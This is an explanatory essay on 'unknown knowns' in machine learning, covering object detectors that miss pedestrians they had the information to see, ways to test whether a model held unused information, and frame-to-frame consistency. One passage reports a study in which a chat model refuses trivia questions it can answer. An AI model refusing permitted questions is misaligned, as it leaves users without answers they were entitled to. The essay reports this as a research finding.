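# Unknown Knowns in Machine Learning: Information a Model Has but Fails to Use

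## What is an unknown known, and whose knowledge is meant?

In machine learning, an unknown known is an error on an input for which the model, or the system around it, had the information needed for the right output. In the usual example, a car's camera films a pedestrian at the kerb. The software marks her in one frame but misses her in the next, a fraction of a second later, though she is still in plain view. The first detection suggests that the software can recognise pedestrians.

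A video is a series of still pictures, or frames, often thirty a second. A detector is a model that takes a frame and returns a list of boxes drawn around the objects in it, each with a class ("pedestrian", "car") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors propose many more boxes than there are objects, so engineers set a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a pedestrian's box scores 0.58 in the first frame and 0.46 in the second. The second list then omits the pedestrian, although the detector proposed a box in the right place. The list would also omit her if the detector had proposed no box near her, so anyone who sees only the final list cannot tell the two cases apart.

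Counting such errors takes a rule for deciding whether a box belongs to an object. The standard measure is intersection over union, or IoU, the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose an annotator draws a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall around a pedestrian, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. A common rule counts an IoU of at least 0.5 as a match. If the detector's box were 20 pixels to the right instead, the IoU would fall to 0.33. The pedestrian would then count as a missed detection and the box as a false alarm, even though the detector clearly responded to the pedestrian. Whether a detection counts as a "miss" therefore depends on two numbers that people chose.

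It also depends on which part of the system one examines. Driving software usually includes a tracker, a component that links detections in successive frames into one object with a history, called a track. If the detector misses the pedestrian for a frame or two, the tracker can continue the track, so that the detector's error does not become an error by the car.

### The four cells

The name "unknown known" comes from a two-by-two table that sorts information by whether an agent has it and whether the agent recognises it.

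| | Information possessed | Information lacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognised** | Known known: the detector marks the pedestrian | Known unknown: the model flags the input as uncertain |
| **Not recognised** | Unknown known: the detector misses a pedestrian whom it had the information to mark | Unknown unknown: the training covered nothing of the kind, and no warning appears |

The idea is much older than the table. A medieval Arabic epigram sorts people into the same four kinds and describes the man who knows without knowing that he knows as asleep and in need of waking. The modern version goes back to the philosopher Ann Kerwin, who drew up a "Map of Ignorance" around 1983 and presented it with Marlys Witte in 1985 and 1986. The map, reproduced in *Taxonomies of the unknown* (2019), has six regions: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, errors, unknown knowns, taboos and denials. Kerwin kept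 the list in *None too solid*, a 1993 article on medical ignorance that glosses the things we do not know we know as "tacit knowing". The table came later. In *How can we know unknown unknowns?* (2019), the psychologist Michael Smithson describes it as a summary of Kerwin's view and traces his own drawing of it to a 2008 book chapter.

The summary dropped two useful categories that Kerwin had kept separate, errors (things one thinks one knows but doesn't) and denials (things too painful to know). A four-cell table has no cell for either, so each has to go into one of the four, and later writers have not agreed on which.

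Most people met the terms through Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense. On 12 February 2002 a reporter asked him about reports that no evidence linked Baghdad directly to terrorist organisations seeking weapons of mass destruction. CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a rush transcript, records his reply that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and that the last kind tends to cause the trouble. He did not mention the fourth combination, unknown knowns. The phrases he used had circulated in American defence procurement since the 1960s. A reporter then asked whether the matter at hand was an unknown unknown, and Rumsfeld declined to say. KMWorld's *Beyond the Unknown Unknowns* objects that if you know you cannot rule out a secret alliance, it is a known unknown.

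The philosopher Slavoj Žižek supplied the missing term in his 2004 London Review of Books article *Between Two Deaths* (which dates the briefing a year too late). He equates unknown knowns with the Freudian unconscious, and his example is the Abu Ghraib prison scandal, with its disavowed beliefs and the practices that people pretend not to know about. This is close to what Kerwin had classed as denial. In Errol Morris's documentary *The Unknown Known* (2013), Rumsfeld first explains the phrase as things you think you know but turn out not to, which is Kerwin's "error". Towards the end, he instead explains it as things you know without knowing that you know them.

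### A definition for machines

In *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Kaushik Madala and Hyunsook Do, computer scientists at the University of North Texas, apply the table to self-driving cars. They begin with an agent, which may be a person, a group or a machine, and a set U of all knowledge. The agent has part of U, called K, and the rest is N.

U = K ∪ N

They then divide K into direct knowledge D, which the agent readily grasps when it sees an object or event, and indirect knowledge I, which it infers from D.

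K = D ∪ I

I = { f(x) | x ∈ P(D) and g(f(x)) ∈ {valid, invalid} }

P(D) is the power set of D, the set of all its subsets, so x can be any subset of what the agent knows directly. The function f maps x to an inference, and g determines whether that inference is valid. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the road and knows that children run after balls can infer that a child may follow. On the most natural reading, that inference belongs to I whether or not she draws it.

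Madala and Do put unknown knowns mostly in I. These are things within the agent's reach that it overlooked because of insufficient analysis, unnoticed presuppositions, a faulty inference, or stress and anxiety. Known unknowns have a few elements in D, enough for the agent to notice that something is there, and none in I. Unknown unknowns lie entirely in N.

The notation clarifies less than it seems to. The condition on g admits invalid inferences along with valid ones, so K contains false conclusions, which few people would call knowledge. The listed causes apply better to a tired engineer than to a neural network. It is also unclear what D would be inside a detector, since its trained weights contain no list of facts. D could be the edges and shapes that the network extracts from the pixels, and I could be the label "pedestrian". A miss would then be a failed inference from evidence already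 extracted. That may be true of some misses, but confirming it would require examining the inside of the detector.

Madala and Do also give a working definition for models that does not require sets. A model has an unknown known when its predictions about an object are correct for the previous or subsequent inputs but wrong for the current one. Because subsequent inputs count, a miss can become an unknown known in hindsight. A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame and detects her in the next meets the definition, as does one that detects her first and then misses her.

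Under this definition, a model counts as having the information if it succeeded on a similar input, but it may not have it. Between the two frames, a van may have covered most of the pedestrian, or the camera may have blurred her, so that the second frame no longer contained what the detector needed. Madala and Do's description of this behaviour as non-deterministic is also unhelpful, because a trained detector normally returns the same boxes for the same pixels. If its output changed, its input most likely changed too, perhaps in a way too small for a person to notice.

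They also claim that once somebody exposes and analyses an unknown known, it becomes a known known, whereas an exposed unknown unknown mostly becomes a known unknown. This is plausible for a person, who often needs only a reminder. It is less clear who has come to know what in the case of a detector, because its weights do not change when an engineer looks at the frame.

### One pedestrian, three points of view

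Madala and Do ask whose knowledge is meant because, on their reading, two safety standards refer mostly to what engineers and safety analysts know. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, a square that resembles Kerwin's but is not the same. UL 4600 recommends feedback loops to track unknowns as they turn up. Madala and Do argue for adding two points of view, that of the vehicle and that of each model inside it.

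Their running example is a car that drives itself through city streets crowded with pedestrians. It has cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. If the pedestrian from the kerb is in front of the car, and the camera's detector marks her in one frame but misses her in the next, the miss is an unknown known for that model.

Whether she is an unknown known for the vehicle depends on the other sensor. Suppose the lidar detects her just as the camera model loses her. If the car's software ranks cameras above lidar, the motion planner proceeds as though nobody were there. The car had her position but did not use it, so she is an unknown known for the vehicle as well. With a different ranking, the lidar's detection gets through and the car brakes, so the vehicle makes no error even though the camera model still does.

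Until someone shows them the frame, the engineers may not know that the detector drops people in this way, and they could not say what causes it. Madala and Do therefore class the cause of the miss as an unknown unknown for the engineers. The same miss is an unknown known for the model.

The labels can also be reversed. In another of their cases, the training images contain no pedestrians of a certain race, and the detector fails on them. These pedestrians are unknown unknowns for the model because it was never trained on them. The engineers know that pedestrians differ in race but assumed that the detector would cope, so for them the failure is an unknown known. A review limited to gaps in the engineers' knowledge would find nothing here, because they already knew the relevant facts.

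Madala and Do are less convincing when they claim that anything the engineers do not know exists must also remain an unknown unknown for the vehicle and its models. A few sentences later, they observe that models can generalise to inputs outside their training data, so a detector might well detect a pedestrian in a reflective costume that no engineer had imagined.

Smithson offers a more general way to separate the parties. He argues that an unknown unknown involves three roles: the person who doesn't know, the possessor of the thing unknown, and the claimant, who makes the statement about it. Nobody can sensibly claim a current unknown unknown of their own. Something similar seems to hold for the missed pedestrian. If the detector could report, at that moment, that it was overlooking someone it was able to mark, it could mark her instead. The claim has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from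 an annotator's labelled frames, the lidar data, or the same detector's output one frame later. So "the model has an unknown known" is always somebody's judgement about the model, and its reliability depends on their grounds for thinking the information was there.

All of this rests on reasoning about examples. Madala and Do call theirs a small running example that serves as a proof of concept. They did not run a detector or count misses. They argue convincingly that the same event deserves different labels from different standpoints, but they give no evidence of how common such events are or what causes them.

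### Other meanings of the same words

Much of machine learning research instead sorts errors by confidence. An early paper in this line, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost's *Beat the Machine*, asked human workers to find a model's unknown unknowns. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) takes its definitions from later work by the same three researchers. A known unknown is an input the model gets wrong with low confidence, and an unknown unknown is one it gets wrong with high confidence. Neither definition depends on the cause of the error.

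In an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, the training images show black dogs and white or brown cats. The available features include nose shape, whiskers, eyes and colour, but colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so a model may learn to rely only on colour. Such a model labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. They call the white dog an unknown unknown, a label that does not depend on whether the model has the information to classify it correctly. Their search method also requires them to assume that the available features could have distinguished such cases, and that bias in the training data kept the model from using them. Whether this makes the white dog an unknown known depends on what the model learned. If it learned only about colour, it cannot use the shape of the nose, even though the nose is visible in the image.

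Others kept the confidence-based meaning of "unknown unknowns". In *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) announced a public contest to find photographs that people read easily but models confidently get wrong. One of their pictures shows a pile of ring-shaped breads that human raters labeled as bagels and the machine labeled as doughnuts. In *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, Han, Dong and Demartini use the term only for wrong predictions with high confidence scores, and connect these errors with classes that the training data represents poorly.

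The usage has precedent. Smithson counts "false convictions" as one of two kinds of unknown unknown, the other being matters of which we are wholly unaware, while Kerwin would have classed them as errors. But the usage classifies errors by the model's confidence, which is separate from what information the model had. If the detector proposed a box for the pedestrian at 0.46 and the threshold removed it, the miss looks like a low-confidence error, a known unknown in Lakkaraju's sense. If it proposed no box, the miss looks like a confident error, an unknown unknown. Either miss could also be an unknown known, since that depends on what information the model had.

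Open-set recognition is the study of classifiers that encounter classes absent from their training. In this field the four names apply to classes and need not involve an error. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, credit Rumsfeld for the scheme and define an unknown known class as one with no training samples but some side-information, such as a description of its attributes. Zebra would be such a class for a classifier that has a list of a zebra's attributes but has never had a picture of one. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) instead uses the name for samples that belong to known classes without our knowing it, such as those that appear at test time. Many researchers in the area don't use the category at all. According to *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020),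 the widespread categorisation has three members, and one can get a fourth by splitting the knowns.

The usage closest to Kerwin's is in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024), where Cheng, Sun and colleagues apply all four cells to a language model's answers to trivia questions. They asked Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from 2023, each question ten times and, in their main setting, counted it as knowing the answer only if all ten replies were correct. An unknown known is a question that the model can answer but refuses to. Through training, the model learned to decline questions it could not answer, but it also began to decline some that it could. Further training on pairs of better and worse replies reduced these unnecessary refusals.

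Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, a model that answers a question correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth counts as not knowing the answer, so its wrong reply cannot be an unknown known. Yet this is about the closest a language model comes to the case of the pedestrian who vanishes for one frame. Cheng and colleagues capture only mistaken refusal, which is one of several ways a model can fail to use information it has.

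A refusal can also be deliberate. A chat model that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent may well have the information, but its developers trained it to decline. The model is behaving as intended, so this is not an unknown known, even though it looks like one from outside. The refusals that Cheng and colleagues count are different because the developers wanted the model to answer whenever it had the information, and it instead gave a stock sentence saying it did not know.

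Žižek's disavowed beliefs are closer to withholding than to oversight, and Madala and Do also blur this distinction. They count the aspects of a design that engineers overlook as unknown knowns, and they allow that the overlooking may be intentional, for instance to reduce scope. But an engineer who leaves snow out of the first release to save work knows about it and has made a choice. Even if that choice is a bad one, snow is a known known for the engineer, though it is an unknown unknown for the car that later drives into a snowfall nobody trained it for.

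## How can we tell that a model had the information it did not use?

Anyone who calls a missed pedestrian an unknown known is claiming that the detector, or the car around it, had what it needed to mark her. Five kinds of evidence can support the claim:

1. The model is right on a nearly identical input.
2. The model proposed a correct candidate, and a later step discarded it.
3. A probe, which is a small model trained to read a given fact from another model's internal activations, finds the right answer there.
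4. Elicitation produces the answer. That is, the model gives it after a change to the prompt, the sampling or a little of the training.
5. Changing a feature inside the model changes the output.

All five can mislead, often because the information came instead from another frame, the labels used to train the probe, or the person running the test.

### The same object one frame away

Madala and Do's definition of an unknown known relies on the nearly identical input, so it wrongly labels the detector's miss an unknown known when a van or heavy blur hides the pedestrian in the second frame. Only a system with memory then has the information. If the tracker still stores her position from a moment ago and the car ignores it, the miss is an unknown known for the car but not for the detector. An annotator can check whether she is hidden by looking at the second frame without the rest of the video.

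A detector can also satisfy Madala and Do's definition by guessing. A detector that tosses a coin at each place where a pedestrian might stand, and draws a box on heads, would miss about half of all pedestrians. In about three quarters of those misses, it would have marked the same person in the frame before or the frame after. Those misses would satisfy the definition even though the detector has no information about pedestrians.

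In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) imagine a language model similar to this detector. The model, UNIFORM, picks every word fragment at random, so it has some chance of producing any correct answer. They argue that a success counts towards an ability only if it is not a coincidence. They propose checking that the output changes when someone alters the input in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the alteration doesn't matter. A detector's box should vanish if an engineer erases the pedestrian from the picture and stay if the engineer shifts the picture by one pixel, and the coin-tosser fails both tests.

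A flickering detector also fails the second half of the check, because it loses the pedestrian after a trivial change. The check therefore has to measure how often the box survives such changes. If it survives 95 of 100, the detector has very likely recognised the pedestrian, and the five failures are candidates for unknown knowns. If it survives 52, the detector is hard to distinguish from a coin flip.

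Better still, the engineer can make the trivial changes to the failed frame itself. Mirroring a picture adds no information, so if the detector finds the pedestrian in the mirrored second frame, the original frame contained what the detector needed. But the engineer must choose the changes beforehand, because someone who tries two hundred and reports only the one that worked has used their own knowledge of where the pedestrian stands to select it.

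### A candidate below the threshold

In the earlier example, the detector proposed a box around the pedestrian with a score of 0.46, and the threshold of 0.5 removed it. This evidence comes from the failed frame itself, so we don't have to infer from other frames. Harding and Sharadin describe a similar case, in which a filter blocks every harmful reply from a language model. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability to produce such replies, even though the model and filter together lack it. The threshold similarly keeps the detector's response to the pedestrian out of the final output.

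Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian because the box around her scores 0.46, which is below the detection threshold. The box's existence is little evidence that the model had information about her, because a detector proposes so many boxes that one of them will overlap almost anything. The score isn't evidence either if boxes over empty pavement score just as high, so it should be compared with scores for similar-looking places that contain nobody. If one empty stretch of kerb in two hundred scores 0.46 or more, the pedestrian's score probably reflects something about her. If one in three does, her score is weak evidence, and lowering the threshold enough to detect her would also produce many false detections.

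A missing candidate does not prove that the detector lacked the information, because the detector may have extracted the relevant shapes in an earlier layer and lost them before the output.

### Information that a reader can use

It is tempting to say that a model has the information whenever the information is present somewhere inside it. In Shannon's information theory, the amount that X tells us about Y is their mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how far knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let X be the pixels of a frame, Y the label (pedestrian or no pedestrian), and t any processing of the pixels. The data processing inequality then holds:

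I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing an image cannot add information about its label, so the raw pixels always contain at least as much of that information as any later layer. If we counted everything in the pixels as information the model had, every miss of a visible pedestrian would be an unknown known, even for an untrained network.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) addresses the same difficulty. An intercepted, encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. The paper therefore defines a family V of readers, which are the prediction rules an observer can apply, and counts only the information that the best reader in V can extract. A reader f assigns a probability to each label, either after seeing X or after seeing nothing (written ∅). The family must also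 allow a reader to ignore X.

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that readers f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Suppose a picture has two pixels, each independently dark or light with equal chance. One lies where a pedestrian's coat would be, and the other lies on the wall behind. A pedestrian is present exactly when the pixels differ, as with a dark coat against a light wall. Half of all pictures contain a pedestrian, so a reader who has not seen the picture has 1 bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. An unrestricted reader compares the pixels and is always right, so the mutual information between the picture and the pedestrian's presence is 1 bit.

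Now let V contain only linear readers, which give each pixel a weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability. Neither pixel is informative on its own, so the best linear reader answers 0.5 every time. Its uncertainty is still 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

Suppose next that a layer of a network compares the pixels and outputs "same" or "different", but noise makes it wrong one time in ten. A linear reader of that output can give the more likely label a probability of 0.9. Its remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the usable information is 0.53 bits. The layer has lost almost half of the mutual information in the pixels, but a linear reader can now use the rest. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the converse point that a layer may hold a lot of information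 about a label in so tangled a form that a simple reader can use very little of it.

These figures are averages, whereas an unknown known is a particular error. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a pointwise version of the measure, which can be negative. Suppose a pedestrian is present and the noise has flipped the layer's output to "same". The reader assigns a probability of 0.1 to a pedestrian being present, compared with 0.5 without the layer's output. The pointwise value is log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5, or about −2.3 bits. So a layer can be informative on average and still lack the information in the frame where the detector fails.

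The definition leaves open which family V to choose, and the answer depends on that choice. If V contains every possible rule, every visible pedestrian the detector misses is an unknown known. If V contains only the detector's own readout (the part that turns internal features into an output) with its trained weights, there are no unknown knowns, since the readout by assumption got the answer wrong. A sensible compromise is to allow rules about as simple as the model's own readout, which is often a single linear layer, but with different weights. Then "the detector had the information" means that a modest change to its last step would have been enough to detect the pedestrian.

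### What a probe may have learned by itself

Researchers can use probes to test whether a model had the information. They collect activations from many inputs, label them, train a probe on some and test it on the rest. The main objection is that a powerful probe may learn to do the task itself from the labels, in which case its accuracy reflects its own training and not what the model had computed.

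Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure whether a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for parts of speech. They also built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Accuracy on the real tags alone would barely have distinguished the two probes. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags.

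Low selectivity is inconclusive and does not show that the information is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also takes it to mean that one cannot tell what the probe has exploited. The control itself has critics. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe built from prompts reached 74.48% on random tags. By this measure it would be the least selective of the probes compared, but other evidence in the same paper pointed the opposite way. The control may be wrong to assume that a model's activations cannot help predict random tags, since each tag depends on the word and the activations carry the word's identity.

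A control therefore has to preserve any shortcut the probe could be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover an answer when transplanted. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in question beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. A probe for pedestrians needs a similar control, because it may have learned only that people tend to stand at kerbs.

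### Getting the answer out

Even a probe that passes every control bypasses the model's own readout. Elicitation uses that readout under different conditions, so the model itself has to produce the answer.

Harding and Sharadin's account of ability explains why this is reasonable. In their example, Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries but fails in a badly lit room. The bad lighting lowers his performance but not his competence. On their definition, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries" to. They say a model "tries" when its output is best explained as directed at the task, without claiming that models have intentions. For a language model, the prompt and the sampling method are background conditions, like the lighting for Kevin.

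*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. Capabilities that appear after light training are harder to classify. Harding and Sharadin hold that a retrained model is strictly a new model, but they accept success after very little retraining as indirect evidence about the old one. That seems right for a detector that starts detecting pedestrians again after a few minutes of further training, provided the new examples did not teach it to recognise them from scratch.

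The most common mistake is to include the answer in the prompt. Harding and Sharadin imagine a user who tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's correct reply is no evidence that it can add. Hints can also supply the missing information, though less obviously. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) studies language models that also take images, and measures success at a task in three conditions: with no help, with the correct answers to the steps it depends on, and with wrong answers to those steps. Suppose a model cannot say whether a pedestrian is looking at the car, but succeeds once someone tells it where she is. The model can evidently judge where she is looking once it has her location, and it failed because it had not located her. The experiment does not show that the model knew where she was, because the experimenter supplied her location.

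A model can also get an answer right by luck. If it guesses blindly among four options, it has about a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. To exclude lucky guesses, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability only if the model's probability of solving it is above a set threshold. That threshold has to be higher than the success rate of blind guessing. The ten-out-of-ten rule that Cheng and colleagues used for trivia questions is a very strict version.

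General ability also differs from success on a particular occasion. Harding and Sharadin distinguish the claim that a player can hit a home run from the claim that he can hit one on the next pitch, and their account concerns the general kind. An unknown known concerns a particular occasion. We know the detector can recognise pedestrians, but we need to find out what information it had in the second frame, so the elicitation has to use that frame.

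### Changing the feature

A model may hold information that does not affect its output. Researchers test for this by altering the model's activations and checking whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about a property from the activations of BERT, another language model from 2018. They trained a linear probe to find the property, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated both steps until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always giving the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

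BERT predicted 94.1% of words correctly when they were visible in its input. Removing detailed part-of-speech information lowered this to 12.3%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 56.5%, so much of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech information in particular. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the most common answer, but removing that information left word prediction at 94.2%, slightly above its original level. The six properties tested showed no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance to the output.

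The phrase boundaries were decodable and apparently unused at that point in the network, but they were not an unknown known, because leaving them unused caused no error. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and it can remove too much. For grammatical dependencies, the random control alone cut accuracy to 12.3%, so the further fall to 7.1% is hard to interpret. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns of this collateral damage, which tends to grow with the power of the intervention. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on completeness (how thoroughly it changes the target property) and selectivity (how well it leaves everything else unchanged). It combines the two in a harmonic mean, so an intervention that does nothing scores poorly even though it is perfectly selective.

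Recent experiments show the same gap between what a probe can read and what a model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, an image model that represents each patch of a picture as a list of numbers called a token, to count black shapes. In the last layers, a linear probe could read the total from a single shape's token with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing that token did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, but copying a shape's token from a picture of two shapes into the run for a picture of one changed the answer from one to two. Someone relying on the probe alone would have picked the wrong layers. Huang and Chang tested only one small model on artificial pictures, and they call their explanation preliminary.

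*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a milder mismatch in Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model. The probe identified a broad band of early layers rather than the specific layer within it where interventions worked.

Copying activations from one input to another can supply the very information the model is being tested for. In Huang and Chang's experiment, the count of two came from the other picture. If an engineer copies the pedestrian's features from the first frame into the second and the detector then marks her, this shows that the readout works, but not whether the second frame's own features contained her. A fairer test would amplify the features already in the second frame, by an amount fixed on other frames, and check that the same amplification does not make the detector mark pedestrians on empty pavement.

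An intervention can also change a model's answers without making them more accurate. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that classifies statements as true or false from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and split those activations into thousands of features. Only two of the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe were among the 16 to which the model's true-or-false answers were most sensitive. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, while deleting features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6% and deleting random ones flipped 1%. Some of that gap is expected because the shared features were chosen partly for the answers' sensitivity to them, and it shrank to 12.2% against 8.5% on held-out statements. In one set of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from true to false and accuracy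 did not improve, so the deletions changed the output without uncovering correct answers that the model was failing to give.

A successful intervention also does not always show that the model computes anything relevant. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. A researcher fits a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's steps, swaps the matching parts of the activations between two inputs, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this problem but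 assumes that the model stores its information linearly. As with usable information, the result means little unless the researcher specifies which maps are allowed.

### A scale of evidence

These tests support claims of different strength, and it helps to grade them.

| Grade | What someone has shown about the failed input | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A simple reader, of a kind stated beforehand, extracts the right answer from the activations and beats suitable controls | The model may have no working route from this information to its output |
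| Reliably elicited | The model itself gives the right answer under most of a set of changes chosen beforehand, none of which supplies it | The changed conditions may do work that the model normally has to do for itself |
| Causally used | A feature drives the output where the model is right, and strengthening it on the failed input corrects the error, while comparable random changes do not | The intervention may have added information or disturbed something else |

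Information that a model failed to use can still be graded "causally used". The grade means that the model normally relies on the feature, but that on this input the feature, though present, was too weak to decide the output. The grades rank how strong the case is that the model had the information, and a case can meet a higher grade without meeting the lower ones. For example, in Huang and Chang's study, middle-layer tokens influenced the answer even though a probe could hardly read the count from them.

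Success on a neighbouring frame is not enough on its own to place a case on the scale, because it concerns a different input, but it is a good reason to look further. A discarded box can rank surprisingly high, since lowering the threshold is about the mildest form of elicitation. If the pedestrian's box at 0.46 clearly outscores the boxes over similar stretches of empty kerb, and the same is true of most of the detector's similar misses, then the detector's own readout had already distinguished her from the background.

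## How often do detectors lose an object they have just recognised, and why?

To count how often a detector drops an object, researchers need video in which each object keeps an identity number from frame to frame. Without those numbers, a detector that finds three people in each of two frames may have found the same three people or a different three. Tung, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough*, used such video to measure consistency, the share of objects present in two adjacent frames that a detector finds in both or misses in both:

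C(i, j) = (|G_i ∩ G_j| − |M_ij| − |M_ji|) / |G_i ∩ G_j|

G_i is the set of objects that annotators marked in frame i. The vertical bars count the members of a set, so |G_i ∩ G_j| is the number of objects in both frames. M_ij contains the shared objects that the detector finds in frame i and misses in frame j. M_ji contains those it misses in frame i and finds in frame j. A video's score is the average over its pairs of adjacent frames.

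In their example, the first frame contains objects A, B and C, and the second contains D, A and B. Only A and B are in both. The detector finds A in both frames but B only in the first, so M_ij contains B, M_ji is empty, and the consistency is (2 − 1 − 0)/2 = 0.5.

Every object in M_ij or M_ji fits Madala and Do's definition of an unknown known, including objects that the annotators mark even though a lamp-post hides most of them.

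Tung and colleagues tested four pretrained detectors on eleven videos from the MOT Challenge, a benchmark for trackers, and discarded boxes that scored below 0.7. Mask-RCNN and Faster-RCNN work in two stages, first proposing regions that may contain an object and then classifying them, while RetinaNet and SSD do everything in one pass. Consistency ranged from 83.2% to 97.1%, depending on the detector and the video, and the two-stage detectors were more accurate and more consistent.

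Because the score applies to a very short interval, even 97.1% means frequent switching between detected and missed. At thirty frames a second, an average object switches about 0.9 times a second at that score and about five times a second at 83.2%.

### What average accuracy hides

Mask-RCNN found three of four people in each of two frames taken 0.03 seconds apart, but it missed a woman in the first and a man in the second. Its accuracy was 75% in both frames, but its consistency across them was (4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

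The same thing can happen at any level of accuracy short of perfection. Suppose a detector finds each object with probability p, independently in every frame. It finds an object in both frames with probability p² and misses it in both with probability (1 − p)², so its expected consistency is

C = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

With p = 0.9, this gives a consistency of 1 − 2(0.9)(0.1) = 0.82. A second detector that finds the same 90% of the objects in every frame and always misses the rest has the same average detection rate, but its consistency is 1. Over ten frames, the first detector misses any given object at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

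It isn't obvious whether consistent or intermittent failures are worse. Tung and colleagues point out that engineers can more easily find the cause of a consistent failure. But a detector that misses the pedestrian at the kerb in every frame is more dangerous to her than one that misses her now and then, because a tracker can bridge a short gap. A detector that finds nothing is perfectly consistent, so a consistency score means little without an accuracy score.

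Real detectors fall between these two cases, because a detector that misses someone in one frame is likely to miss them in the next. If ρ is the correlation between adjacent frames, the formula becomes C = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). A detector with p = 0.9 and a consistency of 0.97 would have a ρ of about 0.83.

Accuracy sets a lower limit on consistency. An object can switch only if the detector misses it in one of the two frames, so the share of objects that switch cannot exceed twice the average miss rate. A detector that finds 90% of objects has a consistency of at least 0.80, so the independent detector's 0.82 is close to the worst possible. A detector that finds 99% has a consistency of at least 0.98.

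Consistency is also a poor measure of how long a gap lasts. A detector that loses the pedestrian for ten frames in a row switches between detecting and missing her twice, while one that loses her in ten separate frames switches twenty times and scores much lower, though its fault may be less dangerous. *Following the Flow* (2026), on detection with event cameras (sensors that record brightness changes at each pixel), therefore also measures the longest run of misses as a share of the time an object is present.

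### Same frame, same boxes

A trained detector normally returns the same boxes for the same frame, so flicker comes from differences between frames.

*ALBIREO* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence that detectors produce the same boxes on different computers. The experiment ran three current detectors on two models of small computer. Its software uses the detector's earlier boxes to decide when to skip a frame, so different boxes could change which frames it skips. For each detector, the share of skipped frames was the same on both computers to within rounding. These shares were calculated over all 200 video clips, so a few differing boxes could have gone unnoticed.

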